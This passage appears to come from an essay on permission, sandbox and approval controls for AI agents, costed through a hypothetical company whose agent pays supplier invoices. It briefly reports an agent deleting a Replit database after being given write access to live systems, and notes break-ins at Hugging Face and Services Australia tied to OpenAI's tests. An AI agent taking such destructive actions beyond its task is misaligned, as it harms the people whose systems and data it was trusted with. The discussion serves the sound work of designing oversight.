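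Fixed limits also tend to loosen over time, because users click "always allow" and nothing tightens the permissions again. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of the Replit database to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. Having a model write the limits solves only part of the problem, since one such method produced 71% of the necessary rules.

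Most products mix these approaches. Of the 21 that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let users set its scope and 14 let them write policies. The accounts company could do the same. Its agent would read invoices and draft letters in a sandbox without asking, pay known accounts within a daily limit, and wait for the manager's approval whenever an account had changed. CaMeL's labels or a simple comparison with the supplier file could be used to identify the payments that need approval.

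At 30 euros an hour, seven hours of prompts and telephone calls cost the company about 213 euros a year. If the manager catches the fraud, the 4,800 euros saved would pay for more than 22 years of these checks. The argument for speed is much stronger where a mistake wastes a few minutes and version control can reverse it.

However, the company's calculation leaves out much of the harm. If it skips the checks, it keeps the 213 euros, but the supplier waits two weeks for its money and may have to borrow. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's tests and saved no time through them, but their staff had to deal with the break-ins. The manager can also be harmed if the company adds agents without adding reviewers, because her name will be on approvals she had no time to read.

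Too much caution also harms outsiders, such as an honest supplier whose payment is late because it changed banks. The company can cover part of these costs by promising in its contracts to pay interest and borrowing costs whenever its agent or its checks delay a valid invoice. This would give it a financial reason to review changed accounts carefully and answer the prompts quickly.
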